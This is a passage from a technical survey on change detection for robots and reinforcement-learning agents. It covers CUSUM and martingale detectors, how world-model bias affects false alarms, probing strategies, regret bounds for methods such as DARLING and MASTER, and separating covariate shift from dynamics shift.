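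A long mean time to a false alarm does not rule out early ones. A detector that sounds immediately in half of runs and after two days in the rest has a mean time of one day. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's detectors avoid this problem because the chance of a false alarm within the first m readings is at most m/M.

For a robot that an operator can inspect and restart, the mean time to a false alarm is probably the more useful measure. Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm makes more sense when a single one would have serious consequences, but with a plain martingale it leads to long delays if the change comes late. A bet that would increase the logarithm of the capital after a change reduces it, on average, for as long as nothing changes. In one example of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, the bet multiplies the capital by e^(p − 0.541). The logarithm of the capital falls by an average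 of 0.041 per reading before the change and can rise by at most 0.459 per reading afterwards. Recovering the loss therefore takes at least about 9% as long as the time before the change. A robot that had walked normally for a day would need more than two hours to detect a fault.

The wine experiment hardly showed this problem, because only 1,000 wines came before the change. For longer runs, Vovk and colleagues recommend CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions, which divide the current capital by its value at earlier times so that old losses cancel. But if the detector mixes several bets, the division does not restore the original mixture. Before the change, the bet that loses most slowly ends up with nearly all the capital, and it may be the wrong bet for detecting the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay can then grow as the square root of M rather than as the logarithm of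 M.

The remedy is to start a new mixture at every reading. Giving each mixture a full unit of starting capital controls the mean time to a false alarm, and the best version matches CUSUM's delay of about log M / D. To control the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the starting capital must total no more than 1 across all mixtures, so later mixtures get less and the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. In a simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations and a 5% limit on that probability, restarting cut the median delay by a factor of about 350 for the latest changes tested.

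In that simulation, the stake for a start at reading k shrinks as k^−1.1. With these stakes, a shift of one standard deviation would take about 41 readings to detect if it happened after a day, and 54 if it happened after a year. These are best-case figures because they assume the detector already has the right bet. The proofs also assume the readings are independent.

### Why successive transitions are not exchangeable

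Conformal p-values are uniform only if the data are exchangeable, which means that every reordering of them is equally probable. An agent's transitions are not exchangeable, because each transition (s, a, s′) ends in the state where the next one begins. Shuffling them would produce a sequence in which a robot, for example, jumps between unrelated postures. *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) gives a similar example from handwritten English, where the letter q is almost always followed by u.

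A conformal martingale that ranks raw states can grow even when the dynamics have not changed. If a robot walks on a flat floor for ten minutes and then climbs a ramp, its later postures will rank as unusual. Ville's inequality then no longer bounds the probability of a false alarm, because the states are not exchangeable. Residuals are a better choice, since those of an exactly correct model are independent and identically distributed once standardised, and therefore exchangeable. An imperfect model's errors come in runs, which breaks exchangeability. For example, a model that is slightly wrong about carpet gives slightly wrong predictions for as long as the robot is on carpet.

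Vovk partly solves this problem by comparing each observation only with earlier ones that have the same label. In a text, instances of the letter "a" can be exchangeable with one another even though the text as a whole is not. A robot could similarly compare hard pushes with earlier hard pushes, as long as the residuals within each group are exchangeable. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead weights the comparisons to allow for mild covariate shift. The e-detectors of Shin and colleagues can avoid assuming exchangeability, since their guarantee only requires the average of each bet, given the past, to be at most 1.

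### Learning scores from samples

*Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels* (Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh, 2025) deals with the dependence between transitions directly. Its method is meant for high-dimensional states, where calculating a density is often infeasible. Many neural networks can represent a density only up to an unknown constant factor. Differentiating the log-density with respect to the next state y removes that constant, so the method uses the conditional score ∇ log p(y | x). This gradient gives the direction in which the log-density rises fastest, and the rate, with the present state x held fixed. An agent would include its action in x so that a change of policy would not look like a change of dynamics.

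Their CUSUM replaces the log-likelihood with the conditional Hyvärinen score,

H(y, x; p) = ½‖∇ log p(y | x)‖² + Δ log p(y | x),

where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to y. Lower values mean a better fit, so the increment is H under the old kernel minus H under the new one. Its average is negative before the change and positive after it. The size of this average is a Fisher divergence, half the mean squared distance between the two conditional scores, which takes over the role of the KL divergence. If both kernels predict normal distributions with the same variance σ², the increment is just the log-likelihood ratio divided by σ². With unit variance, the method is ordinary CUSUM.

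A neural network ψ can learn the conditional score from pairs of successive states, by minimising the average of ½‖ψ‖² plus the sum of the derivatives ∂ψᵢ/∂yᵢ. The method needs no formula for the new kernel, but it does need two such networks, one trained on data from before the change and one on data from after it. This is a serious limitation for a robot, because the method suits faults that engineers have already recorded. The kernel CUSUM of Flynn and Yoo needs only samples from before the change and a lower bound on the distance between the old and new distributions. On their signal with the doubled standard deviation, it raised the alarm 25 readings after the change, compared with 12 for exact CUSUM. They ran each method only once on this signal, and their theory assumes independent readings.

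Chen and colleagues add two conditions to prove a guarantee for dependent data. They truncate every increment to lie between −K and K, which also stops a single extreme reading, such as from a stone underfoot, from triggering the alarm. They also assume Doeblin's condition, which requires a number of steps l, a probability λ above zero and a fixed distribution such that, from any starting state, the process after l steps behaves with probability at least λ like a draw from that distribution. The influence of the starting state therefore fades at a rate that doesn't depend on that state. A robot that could become permanently trapped in either of two rooms would violate this condition.

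Under these conditions, the guarantees for a threshold b are

mean time to false alarm ≥ 0.94 · exp(4d(b − c)/c²)

delay ≲ (b + c)/I,

where d is the average downward drift before the change, I is the average upward drift after it, and c = 2(l + 1)K/λ. The delay therefore still grows with the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm, but the constants are poor. In a ten-dimensional simulation, K was 600 and d was 513. Chen and colleagues could not calculate c, so they set it to 2.05K because this matched the results. By its definition, however, c is at least 4K, since l is at least 1 and λ is at most 1. The false-alarm curve that they plot is therefore not a proven bound for their simulation. With c = 4K, guaranteeing 864,000 readings between false alarms would take a threshold of about 41,000. Since no reading can add more than 600, the alarm would take at least 68 readings.

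The detector did better than that in practice. Without truncation, it found a simulated change after 16 readings. But the change was large, with the standard deviation of the noise rising from 0.3 to 0.5 in all ten dimensions. The change in noise alone gives a KL divergence of about 3.8 per reading, so exact CUSUM with a threshold of 13.7 would need about four readings. The false-alarm rates are not matched, so this comparison is rough. Chen and colleagues also tried the method on motion-capture recordings of people.

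For independent data, multiplying the increment by a suitable constant restores the usual guarantee that a threshold of log M gives a mean time to false alarm of at least M. *Score-Based Quickest Change Detection and Fault Identification for Multi-Stream Signals* (Chen, Moushegian and colleagues, 2025) uses a constant that makes the exponential of the scaled increment average 1 before the change. Finding this constant still requires accurate knowledge of the old distribution.

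### What model error does to the guarantee

All of these guarantees assume something about the residuals before the change, and an imperfect world model can break that assumption. If the model's predictions are always too low by 0.6 standard deviations, the sum in a CUSUM tuned to a shift of one standard deviation drifts up by 0.1 per reading instead of down by 0.5. With a threshold of 13.7, this causes a false alarm after about 100 readings on average, even though the environment hasn't changed. Dividing the threshold by the drift would give 137 readings, but the alarm comes sooner because the resets to zero discard some of the downward moves.

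The Brownian approximation gives these averages for other biases, at ten readings a second:

| Bias (standard deviations) | Drift per reading | Mean time to false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 6.6 days |
| 0.1 | −0.4 | 13 hours |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 69 minutes |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 8 minutes |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 78 seconds |
| 0.5 | 0 | 22 seconds |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | 10 seconds |

Such biases are physically small. If the model's errors in predicting a knee's speed have a standard deviation of 0.2 radians per second, a bias of 0.6 standard deviations is only 0.12 radians per second. Reducing the model's random error without reducing its bias makes the problem worse, because the same bias is then more standard deviations. If the model underestimates the spread, so that the residuals have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, the mean time to false alarm falls from 6.6 days to about three hours. A bias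 in the opposite direction from the fault delays detection. With a bias of −0.3, the same fault raises the mean residual only to 0.7, and the delay increases from about 27 readings to 68.

Detectors that look for shifts of any size are even more sensitive. With a bias of 0.2, the evidence in a GLR test grows by about 0.02 per reading. If the test's window is long enough, the evidence will reach 13.7 in a little over a minute, whereas the CUSUM above lasts over an hour. A shorter window prevents this, but also makes the test miss real shifts of that size.

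One remedy is to learn after deployment what normal residuals look like. A GLR test can estimate the old mean from readings taken before the change, and conformal p-values depend only on ranks, which stay the same if every residual is too high by the same amount. This works for a constant bias but not for one that varies with the terrain or the task, because a move to new terrain then looks like a shift in the mean.

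The alternative is to allow for the bias in advance. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe robust tests that satisfy the false-alarm limit for every old distribution in a chosen class and minimise the worst delay over all the possible pairs of old and new distributions. An e-detector can do something similar by using bets of the form

B = exp(λ(x − 0.6) − λ²/2), with λ > 0.

For normal residuals with unit variance, the average of B is at most 1 whenever their mean, given the past, is 0.6 or less. The guarantee therefore holds even if the bias varies from state to state, as long as it never exceeds 0.6. Allowing for this much bias lengthens the delay. If the model is actually unbiased and a fault raises the mean residual to 1, only the 0.4 above the limit counts as evidence. The best choice of λ is then 0.4, which yields 0.08 per reading, and the delay rises from about 27 readings (2.7 seconds)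 to about 171 (17 seconds). If a fault leaves the mean residual at 0.6 or below, this detector cannot reliably detect it.

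## Theory for agents whose actions decide what they can observe

The detectors described so far process whatever readings arrive. An agent's own actions help determine those readings, so its policy affects the detection delay. If the policy never uses a transition, a change in that transition produces no evidence, so even an ideal detector will miss it.

### A change that the best policy never meets

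Suppose a delivery robot can reach a packing station by a corridor or by a lift. It gets a reward of 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. The corridor gets it there on time on 80% of trips and the lift on 50%, so the best policy is always to take the corridor. Then a technician repairs the lift, which now gets the robot there on time on 90% of trips. The lift is now the better choice, but a robot that always takes the corridor sees the same distribution of results as before. Every log-likelihood ratio is therefore zero, CUSUM stays at zero, and the robot keeps taking the corridor, averaging 0.1 less reward per trip than it would get by taking the lift.

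The remedy is probing, which here means taking the lift now and then to check on it. After the repair, each lift trip gives an average of 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 units of evidence, so a CUSUM threshold of 13.7 takes about 37 lift trips to reach. Before the repair, each lift trip costs 0.3 in lost reward. If the repair comes after 10,000 trips, the costs are roughly these:

| Lift trips | Delay after the repair | Reward lost by probing before the repair | Reward lost during the delay | Total |
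|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | unlimited | 0 | 0.1 per trip, indefinitely | unlimited |
| 1 in 300 | 11,200 trips | 10 | 1,110 | 1,120 |
| 1 in 100 | 3,700 trips | 30 | 370 | 400 |
| 1 in 30 | 1,100 trips | 100 | 110 | 210 |
| 1 in 10 | 370 trips | 300 | 33 | 333 |

With one probe in every n trips and T trips before the repair, the total loss is about 0.3T/n + 3.7n. The best n makes the two terms equal and gives a total of about 2.1√T, so a run four times as long has twice the loss. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (Li and Hsieh, 2026) proves a bound that also grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, for choices among options whose states keep changing whether or not the agent picks them. Its method explores less as time passes.

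An agent can detect some changes without probing for them. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) studies controllers that try to hold a system's output steady. An ideal controller leaves only noise in the output, so a relevant change shows up as extra variation during normal operation. The loss then grows only logarithmically with running time. The walking robot with weakened motors is closer to this case than to the lift, because every step tests its motors.

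### Probing when suspicion rises

Banerjee and colleagues call the average evidence per step that a policy collects after a change its information number. When both kernels are known, the most informative action in state s is the one that maximises

Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) log( P₁(s′ | s, a) / P₀(s′ | s, a) ), summed over next states s′.

An agent that always took the most informative action would detect the change fastest but might earn very little reward before the change. A compromise uses two thresholds, B and a higher one, A. While the detection statistic is at or below B, the agent follows the best policy for the old environment. When the statistic is between B and A, the agent takes the most informative actions, and it returns to the old policy if the statistic falls back below B. Once the statistic exceeds A, the agent adopts the best policy for the new environment.

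They tested the rule on a simulated warehouse in which the distribution of daily demand changes. Each day the manager orders stock, pays to store what is left over, and pays a penalty for every sale lost because stock ran out. When the warehouse had room for 20 items and the penalty was 100, the cost was 4,057 for an oracle that knew the change-point, 4,579 for the two-threshold rule, and 4,980 for a single-threshold detector that never probed. Across the six settings they tried, probing removed between 29% and 43% of the excess cost over the oracle. They had tuned the thresholds of both rules for the lowest cost, so a designer who has to guess them should expect a smaller gain.

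The rule's weakness is that it starts to probe only after the statistic has risen, and in the lift example the CUSUM statistic never rises. The Shiryaev–Roberts recursion adds 1 at every step, so its statistic rises even when the readings carry no information. It passes B after about B uninformative steps, and the robot tries the lift. This is a substantial advantage over CUSUM for an agent that can choose its own observations, though Banerjee and colleagues chose Shiryaev–Roberts for some of their simulations because it was easy to implement.

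### Monitoring the reward alone

The two-threshold rule needs both kernels. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, adapt it to an agent that knows neither. The agent learns a policy by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state without modelling the transitions. It then monitors its reward R with

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Rₙ − μ₀ − ησ₀),

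where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over an earlier period, and η sets how large a rise in reward to ignore. A mirror-image version looks for falls.

Their example is again a warehouse, this time with room for five items, and it shows how a good policy can hide a change. When demand is low, the best policy keeps little stock. If two items are on the shelf and both sell, the manager can't tell whether two customers came or ten. Keeping the warehouse full reveals the whole demand up to five, and in their simulations this policy detected changes fastest. These are some of the average delays, with a false-alarm probability of about 1% or less:

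| Average daily demand, before and after | Delay with full stock | Delay with the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 → 4 | 19 days | 175 days |
| 2 → 3 | 63 days | 344 days |
| 4 → 1.8 | 96 days | 228 days |
| 3 → 1 | 17.5 days | 22 days |

Chen and colleagues also give a short argument for detecting a change and then switching policy. Compared with an oracle, the agent loses at most about the average detection delay multiplied by the largest possible reward per step. This bound is reassuring when the information number is large, but in the lift example that number is zero and the delay has no limit.

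Tracking every transition becomes impractical when there are many states, so the detector monitors the reward instead. It can therefore respond only to changes that move the average reward by more than ησ₀. With η = 0.92, the value used in some tests, the average has to move by almost a full standard deviation. If a robot's brakes weaken while it is earning reward for speed, its average reward may not change until it needs to stop. The average reward can also change when the dynamics have not, for example because the robot has been sent on harder routes.

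Their algorithm compares the rewards it earns while probing with a benchmark from its ordinary policy. If probing itself lowers the reward, a detector that looks for falls is more likely to raise a false alarm. A detector that uses the residuals of a world model largely avoids this, since the model's predictions already take the action into account.

### Forgetting, scheduled restarts and restarts after an alarm

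Theorists usually judge learning agents in changing environments by their regret, the reward lost compared with always following the best policy for the current environment. They mostly assume a piecewise-stationary environment, which stays constant between a limited number of abrupt changes. Agents commonly cope with such changes in three ways.

An agent with a sliding window learns only from its most recent observations. It needs no alarm, because old data drop out of the window. It also probes without being told to. Once its last lift trip has dropped out, it has no data on the lift and so has a reason to try it again. But it discards good data even when nothing has changed, so the length of the window limits how precise its estimates can become.

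An agent with scheduled restarts discards everything it has learned at fixed times. A version of UCRL2, a standard learning algorithm, restarts at about step i³/K² for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. K is the number of changes, which the designer has to know in advance. With 10 changes in a million steps, the algorithm restarts about 464 times.

Restarting after an alarm avoids most of this waste if the detector works. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023) compares how the regret bounds of several methods grow with the length of the run, T. The bounds for two sliding-window methods grow as T^(2/3) and T^(3/4), and the bound for scheduled restarts grows as T^(2/3). The bound for the paper's own method, which restarts after an alarm, grows as T^(1/2). When a run becomes 100 times longer with the same number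 of changes, a T^(1/2) bound grows 10-fold, a T^(2/3) bound 22-fold and a T^(3/4) bound 32-fold.

A restart also forces the agent to learn its task again. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a rule that takes this into account. The rule divides the remaining time into blocks about as long as the agent took to learn. The agent restarts only if one poor block of relearning, followed by better blocks, would give more total reward than carrying on as before. Near the end of a run, even a real change may not justify a restart. This rule also monitors only the reward, so it would miss the repaired lift.

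### MASTER and its indirect tests

Designers rarely know how many changes to expect. Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo designed MASTER, published in 2021, to work without this knowledge and with almost any learning algorithm. It runs several copies of the algorithm over time spans of different lengths, chosen partly at random. The copy with the shortest current span selects the action. Each copy also gives an optimistic estimate of the best reward available.

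MASTER tests rewards rather than transitions. One test checks whether any copy's average reward over its whole span is well above the lowest optimistic estimate since the current block began, which suggests that the environment has improved. The other checks whether rewards fall well below the estimates on average, which suggests that it has got worse. In both tests, the difference must exceed a margin that the regret proof requires.

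That margin is the problem. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither difference can exceed 1. In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024), the margin for the test for improvement is at least

54(log₂T + 1) log(T/δ) / √T,

where T is the planned length of the run and δ is the allowed probability of error. Even with δ close to 1, which would make the guarantee worthless, the margin stays above 1 until T reaches 1.24 billion steps. A robot that takes fifty steps a second would need more than nine months to get there. The margin for the test for deterioration is a third as large, so by the same calculation it could fire in runs of about 80 million steps, or 19 days. Realistic values of δ make both figures longer. The regret bound has a similar weakness, since it exceeds the largest possible loss for every run of up to 4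 × 10¹⁴ steps.

Gerogiannis and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of a problem with five actions, one state and 100,000 steps. MASTER did not raise an alarm in any setting, and its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarted at random on 5% of steps. Methods that used a GLR test did much better but were still far from perfect. With 101 evenly spaced changes, the version with forced probing raised an average of 69 alarms when the changes were moderate in size, but only 22 when they were small and always turned the worst action into the best.

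GLR methods without forced probing had even lower regret on the changes of moderate size. Their learning algorithms still explored a little, and many of the changes affected actions that the methods were already using. Forced probing guards against missing changes like the lift repair, but it can add more regret than it prevents if such changes are rare.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, later found an error in MASTER's regret proof. The proof conditions on an event that changes the probabilities of MASTER's random schedule, but still uses the original probabilities. They know of no way to repair it. They also calculate that in environments with finitely many states and actions, MASTER's tests would need at least about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes before they could signal a change.

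### A detector for every state and action

The method of Alami and colleagues tests the transitions directly. It combines UCRL2 with a detector called R-BOCPD (restarted Bayesian online change-point detection). UCRL2 keeps a range of plausible values for every reward and transition probability and plans as if the most favourable combination were true, so it tries actions it has little data on.

Each state-action pair has its own detector, which receives the states that follow that pair. The detector runs a set of forecasters, one for each time the current dynamics might have begun. Each forecaster counts the outcomes since its starting time and adds 1 to every count before predicting. For example, after 8 on-time arrivals in 10 trips, it predicts that the next trip will arrive on time with probability (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 75%. Forecasters that predict badly lose weight. If a forecaster with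 a later starting time outweighs the one that began at the last restart, the detector raises an alarm, and UCRL2 discards its data on every state and action.

With suitable settings, the probability of a false alarm stays below δ, and for small δ the delay is of the order of log(1/δ) divided by the KL divergence, as in the classical theory. The regret is then at most of the order of

D·O·√(A·T·K·log(T/δ)) + K·log(K/δ) / (smallest KL divergence),

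for O states, A actions, K changes and T steps. D is the diameter, the average number of steps needed to get between the two states that are furthest apart, using the best policy for that journey. The left-hand term is the cost of relearning, and the right-hand term is the cost of late detection.

Neither term depends on how often the agent visits the pair that changed. The delay theorem measures delay in observations of that pair, but the regret bound uses the result as if it were measured in steps of the run. The difference is large in the lift example, where the robot might make hundreds of trips for every one by lift. UCRL2 would still go back to the lift, but less and less often, because its range of plausible values widens only logarithmically with time. The bound is therefore most convincing for changes that affect what the agent is already doing. In simulations with 4 to 16 states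 and about 50,000 steps, the method earned nearly as much reward as a version of UCRL2 that was given every change-point.

### DARLING

DARLING, short for Detection Augmented Reinforcement Learning, deals with this gap by scheduling its probes. It wraps around an ordinary learning algorithm, the base learner, and works in episodes of H steps. The base learner runs in most episodes, but at regular intervals DARLING inserts a probing episode, in which it chooses every action uniformly at random. It uses the resulting data only to test for changes and freezes the base learner during these episodes, so the probes can't disturb the base learner's learning or invalidate its guarantees.

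DARLING monitors a probe set of combinations, each consisting of a state, an action and a step within the episode. The set must be large enough that any change affects at least one combination in it. If nothing is known about which changes are possible, the set must include every combination. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 400.

Each of the 400 combinations has one history of rewards and one history for each of the ten possible next states, which makes 4,400 histories in total. If the next state is number 3, DARLING adds a 1 to the history for state 3 and a 0 to the histories for the other nine. The average of each next-state history estimates a transition probability, so a change in the kernel appears as a shift in these averages. A detector such as the GLR test checks each history whenever it gets a new entry. If the detector raises an alarm for any history, DARLING waits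 for the end of the episode, then resets the base learner and erases all the histories.

The regret is at most of the order of √(SAH³NT), ignoring logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions, N changes and T episodes. Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, except by such factors. The formula can be roughly derived from the regret of the best base learners, which is about √(SAH³T) when nothing changes. N changes divide the run into N + 1 parts. If these are equally long, each adds a regret of about √(SAH³T/(N + 1)), which makes √(SAH³(N + 1)T) in total. The lower bound comes from environments in which one action is slightly better than the rest and a different action takes its place after each change, so the agent has to search again without any help from what it learned before. In the worst case, therefore, most of the regret caused by a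 change comes from having to learn again, and detection adds little.

This holds under two conditions. One is reachability, which requires random actions to reach every state in the probe set, at every step, with at least some minimum probability. This condition can fail badly. For example, if reaching a state takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each, random actions reach it about once in a million episodes.

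The separation condition requires enough time between changes for the detector to collect data before and after each one. Suppose an agent acting at random reaches a state in 5% of episodes and then takes the relevant action a quarter of the time. If the detector needs 50 such observations after a change, collecting them takes about 4,000 probing episodes. If one episode in a hundred is a probe, the changes have to be more than 400,000 episodes apart.

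*The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) explains why theorists often assume separation between changes. After a missed change, the detector's reference data mix old and new observations. If an average moves from 0 to 2 unnoticed and later to 1, the mixture may also average about 1, which makes the later change hard to detect. The paper studies a simpler problem, in which a learner tracks a changing average without choosing actions. Its method needs no separation condition because it is designed to react to large shifts and ignore those too small or too brief to add much error. The method's total squared error grows only as the number of changes times log T, which is close to the best possible.

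DARLING has a version for environments with too many states to list. It assumes the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features, so it needs at most d well-chosen combinations per step. Its regret, of order d√(H³NT), also matches a lower bound, but only if the designer knows the relevant reachability probabilities.

The experiments used 50,000 episodes of "combination lock" tasks, in which reward depends on a long sequence of correct actions. The environment changed up to 659 times on average. DARLING earned more reward than every other method, including MASTER, in all the piecewise-stationary tests, and it also did well when the environment drifted. On the tasks with listed states, it took 0.41 milliseconds per episode, compared with 1.35 for MASTER.

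These results are good evidence that the whole package works, but weaker evidence that the detector does. Most of the tests broke the reachability and separation conditions, so the theorem does not explain their results. Probing was also very rare. Before the first restart, the fraction of probing episodes was √(SAH)/(2√T (log T)²). For an environment with 400 combinations, that is about one episode in 2,600, or 19 in the whole run. In the fastest setting, the environment changed every 76 episodes on average. Nineteen random episodes would give 190 observations for 400 combinations, which is far too few for a GLR test. In an environment of that size, DARLING's reward would come almost entirely from its base learner, which the competing methods did not share.

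### What low regret allows

A regret bound limits the total loss but not how it is distributed. If each delivery is worth at most 1, a regret of 1,000 over a million deliveries could mean that every delivery is very slightly late, or that a thousand of them end in a collision. The bounds are also loose. For the environment with 400 combinations, 10 changes and a million episodes, √(SAH³NT) is about 630,000. The agent would lose that much by earning nothing in 63,000 episodes, and the full bound is larger because it includes logarithmic factors.

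The assumptions behind these bounds also leave out the worst outcomes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a wrecked robot counts as no worse than a wasted episode. In DARLING's setting, each episode starts normally whatever happened in the last one. Alami and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage. A designer can give a crash a much larger penalty and rescale the rewards back to between 0 and 1, but ordinary gains then become tiny and the bound on crashes hardly improves.

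Some dangerous changes cause no regret until it is too late. Suppose the delivery robot's emergency brake fails. The best policy never uses the brake on an ordinary trip, so the robot's regret stays at zero until something blocks the corridor. The failure of a fallback is often similar, since the agent uses the fallback only after an alarm. Ignoring changes that have little effect on reward is sensible for keeping regret low, but a method that does this would ignore the brake failure.

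Probing can be dangerous too. A walking robot that chooses its joint targets at random will probably fall, and under a √T schedule the number of these probing episodes keeps growing as long as the robot runs. Restarting is also risky, because the robot then relearns by trial and error with a body that has just become less reliable. Stopping would be safer, but an agent that stops at every alarm will have high regret.

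Restricting the probes to safe actions helps only if those actions reveal the changes that matter. In the linear setting, an earlier version of *DARLING* shows that no algorithm can detect certain changes if its data come from too narrow a set of states and actions. Sometimes the physics makes a narrow set sufficient. For example, gentle pushes are enough to reveal the weak motor, though they take longer than hard ones. A robot could also test its emergency brake at walking pace before each trip, if a brake that works at low speed also works at high speed.

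## Telling changed dynamics from unfamiliar situations

A walking robot's prediction errors can grow because its motors have weakened or because it has walked onto ground its world model wasn't trained on. Weakened motors require a repair or a new model, while unfamiliar ground requires more data about that ground, and the model may still be accurate everywhere else. Most of the detectors described so far would raise the same alarm in both cases.

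### Covariate shift and dynamics shift

Each reading is a transition (s, a, s′), and its probability is a product of two factors:

p(s, a, s′) = p(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a).

The factor p(s, a) is how often the agent is in state s and takes action a, which depends on its task, route and policy. The other factor is the transition kernel. Covariate shift is a change in p(s, a) while the kernel stays the same, and dynamics shift is a change in the kernel.

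A detector that tests whole transitions responds to both, because the KL divergence splits in the same way:

KL of transitions = KL of (s, a) + average KL of s′ given (s, a).

Suppose the robot spent 5% of its training on ramps, and a new route puts it on ramps half the time. The change of route alone contributes an average of 0.5 log(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.05) ≈ 0.83 per reading. If the readings were independent, a CUSUM with a threshold of 13.7 would raise an alarm after about 17 readings, although nothing is wrong with the robot.

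Testing residuals can tell changed dynamics from unfamiliar situations only where the world model is accurate. If the model was trained on too few ramps and its predictions there are too low by one standard deviation, residuals on a ramp have the same distribution as residuals on a flat floor after a fault that shifts them by the same amount, so no threshold can separate the two.

### The back of the door

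Zollicoffer and colleagues produced this confusion in a small simulated grid world. Their agent learned to go through a door from the left side of the map to a goal on the right. It had no reason to turn round, so its world model received few images of the door from behind. The researchers then disabled the goal and counted only the agent's interactions with it as novel. Their detector, which measures how much each new image changes the world model's estimate of the state, had an accuracy of 0.49, compared with 0.46 and 0.21 for two other detectors. It also flagged the unfamiliar view of the door, even though the door had not changed.

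When the researchers trained the agent from both sides of the map, their detector's accuracy rose to 0.91 because the better coverage in the training data removed most of the errors. They tested this on only one tiny map, though, and the remedy worked because they knew which view was missing. The experiment also shows a weakness in the simpler method of scoring detectors only on whether they raise an alarm. The environment really had changed, so that method would have counted an alarm about the door as a success.

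Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, argue that world models always have such gaps in practice. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the same data as the world model. It reconstructs unfamiliar states badly, so a planner can use the reconstruction error to avoid them. For a simulated robot arm that moves a cloth, this reduced the average final distance from the goal from 9.2 to 5.4, though the test covered only five scenes and the figure is for the best of four settings. Because the autoencoder monitors only states, it would miss a motor fault that left the robot in familiar ones.

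### Comparing like with like

Vovk's martingales for concept shift, which compare each observation only with earlier ones that have the same label, can also ignore changes in how often each label occurs. For images of handwritten digits, the method has three steps:

1. Score each image by its distance to the nearest image of a different digit, divided by its distance to the nearest image of the same digit.
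2. Calculate a conformal p-value by ranking the score only among images of the same digit.
3. Bet against the p-values being uniform, as in any conformal test martingale.

If 3s become more common but look the same as before, a new 3 is still equally likely to have any rank among the 3s, so the capital does not grow on average. If people start writing 3s differently, some ranks become more likely than others and the capital can grow.

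Vovk pairs this with a martingale that gives every image the average score for its digit, so it grows only when the mix of digits changes. If the data are exchangeable, the product of the two martingales is also a martingale. The total evidence of change therefore splits exactly into evidence about the images and evidence about the mix.

On the USPS data set of 9,298 handwritten digits, an ordinary conformal martingale multiplied its capital by more than 10¹⁸. The martingale for concept shift reached about 10¹⁰, and it began to climb only in the last 2,007 images, originally a separate test set. The martingale for the mix of digits ended even higher than the ordinary one, so a change in the mix is enough to explain the ordinary martingale's result. But the concept-shift martingale's growth is overwhelming evidence that the digits' appearance changed too. Vovk chose the betting parameters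 partly because they worked well on these data, but that could hardly account for a factor of 10¹⁰.

Vovk defines concept shift as a change in the images given the label, since the writer's intended digit causes the image. For an agent, the present state and action cause the next state, so they must serve as the label. Vovk points out that any feature with finitely many values can fill this role, so an engineer could sort transitions into cells such as "ramp, hard push" and rank each residual within its cell. The inaccurate model of ramps then causes no trouble, because new ramp residuals are compared with old ones, and both average 1.

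The difficulty is the number of cells. Splitting each of 12 joint angles and 12 joint targets into just two ranges gives 2²⁴ cells, or about 17 million. At fifty readings a second, the robot would need 93 hours to visit each of them once. Coarser cells reduce that number but allow covariate shift within a cell. If one cell covers every ramp from 5° to 20° and the new route has only steep ones, the ranks within the cell can change even though the kernel has not.

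When states are continuous, any useful test for changed dynamics has to make some assumption. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that conditional independence can be tested when the variable held fixed is discrete, but when it is continuous, no test that is valid for every distribution does better than guessing. Shah and Peters first proved the impossibility result in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) extends it to comparing two samples, such as transitions from before and after a suspected fault. If a test's false-alarm probability is at most α for every unchanged kernel, its probability of detecting any real change is also at most α.

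The reason is that the robot never returns to exactly the same state. An unchanged kernel could in principle vary so sharply between nearby states that the slightly different states visited this week give different outcomes from last week's. To rule this out, the engineer has to make an assumption, such as that a knee bent at 30.0° responds almost like one bent at 30.1°. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) reviews tests that rely on such smoothness. Another option is to use a good world model. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) shows that a valid and useful test is easy to construct from the true conditional averages, so the main difficulty is estimating them.

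### Reweighting the old data

WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, uses weights instead of cells. In an agent's terms, it works like this:

1. The main monitor takes the absolute residual of each prediction, ranks it among a calibration set of earlier ones to get a p-value, and bets against uniformity.
2. An input monitor runs a separate conformal martingale on the states and actions alone, scoring each by its distance to its nearest neighbour.
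3. When the input monitor's capital passes a threshold, a classifier starts learning to tell recent inputs from old ones. Its output gives an estimate of the ratio w = (new frequency) / (old frequency) for each kind of input.
4. From then on, the main monitor weights each calibration residual by w.

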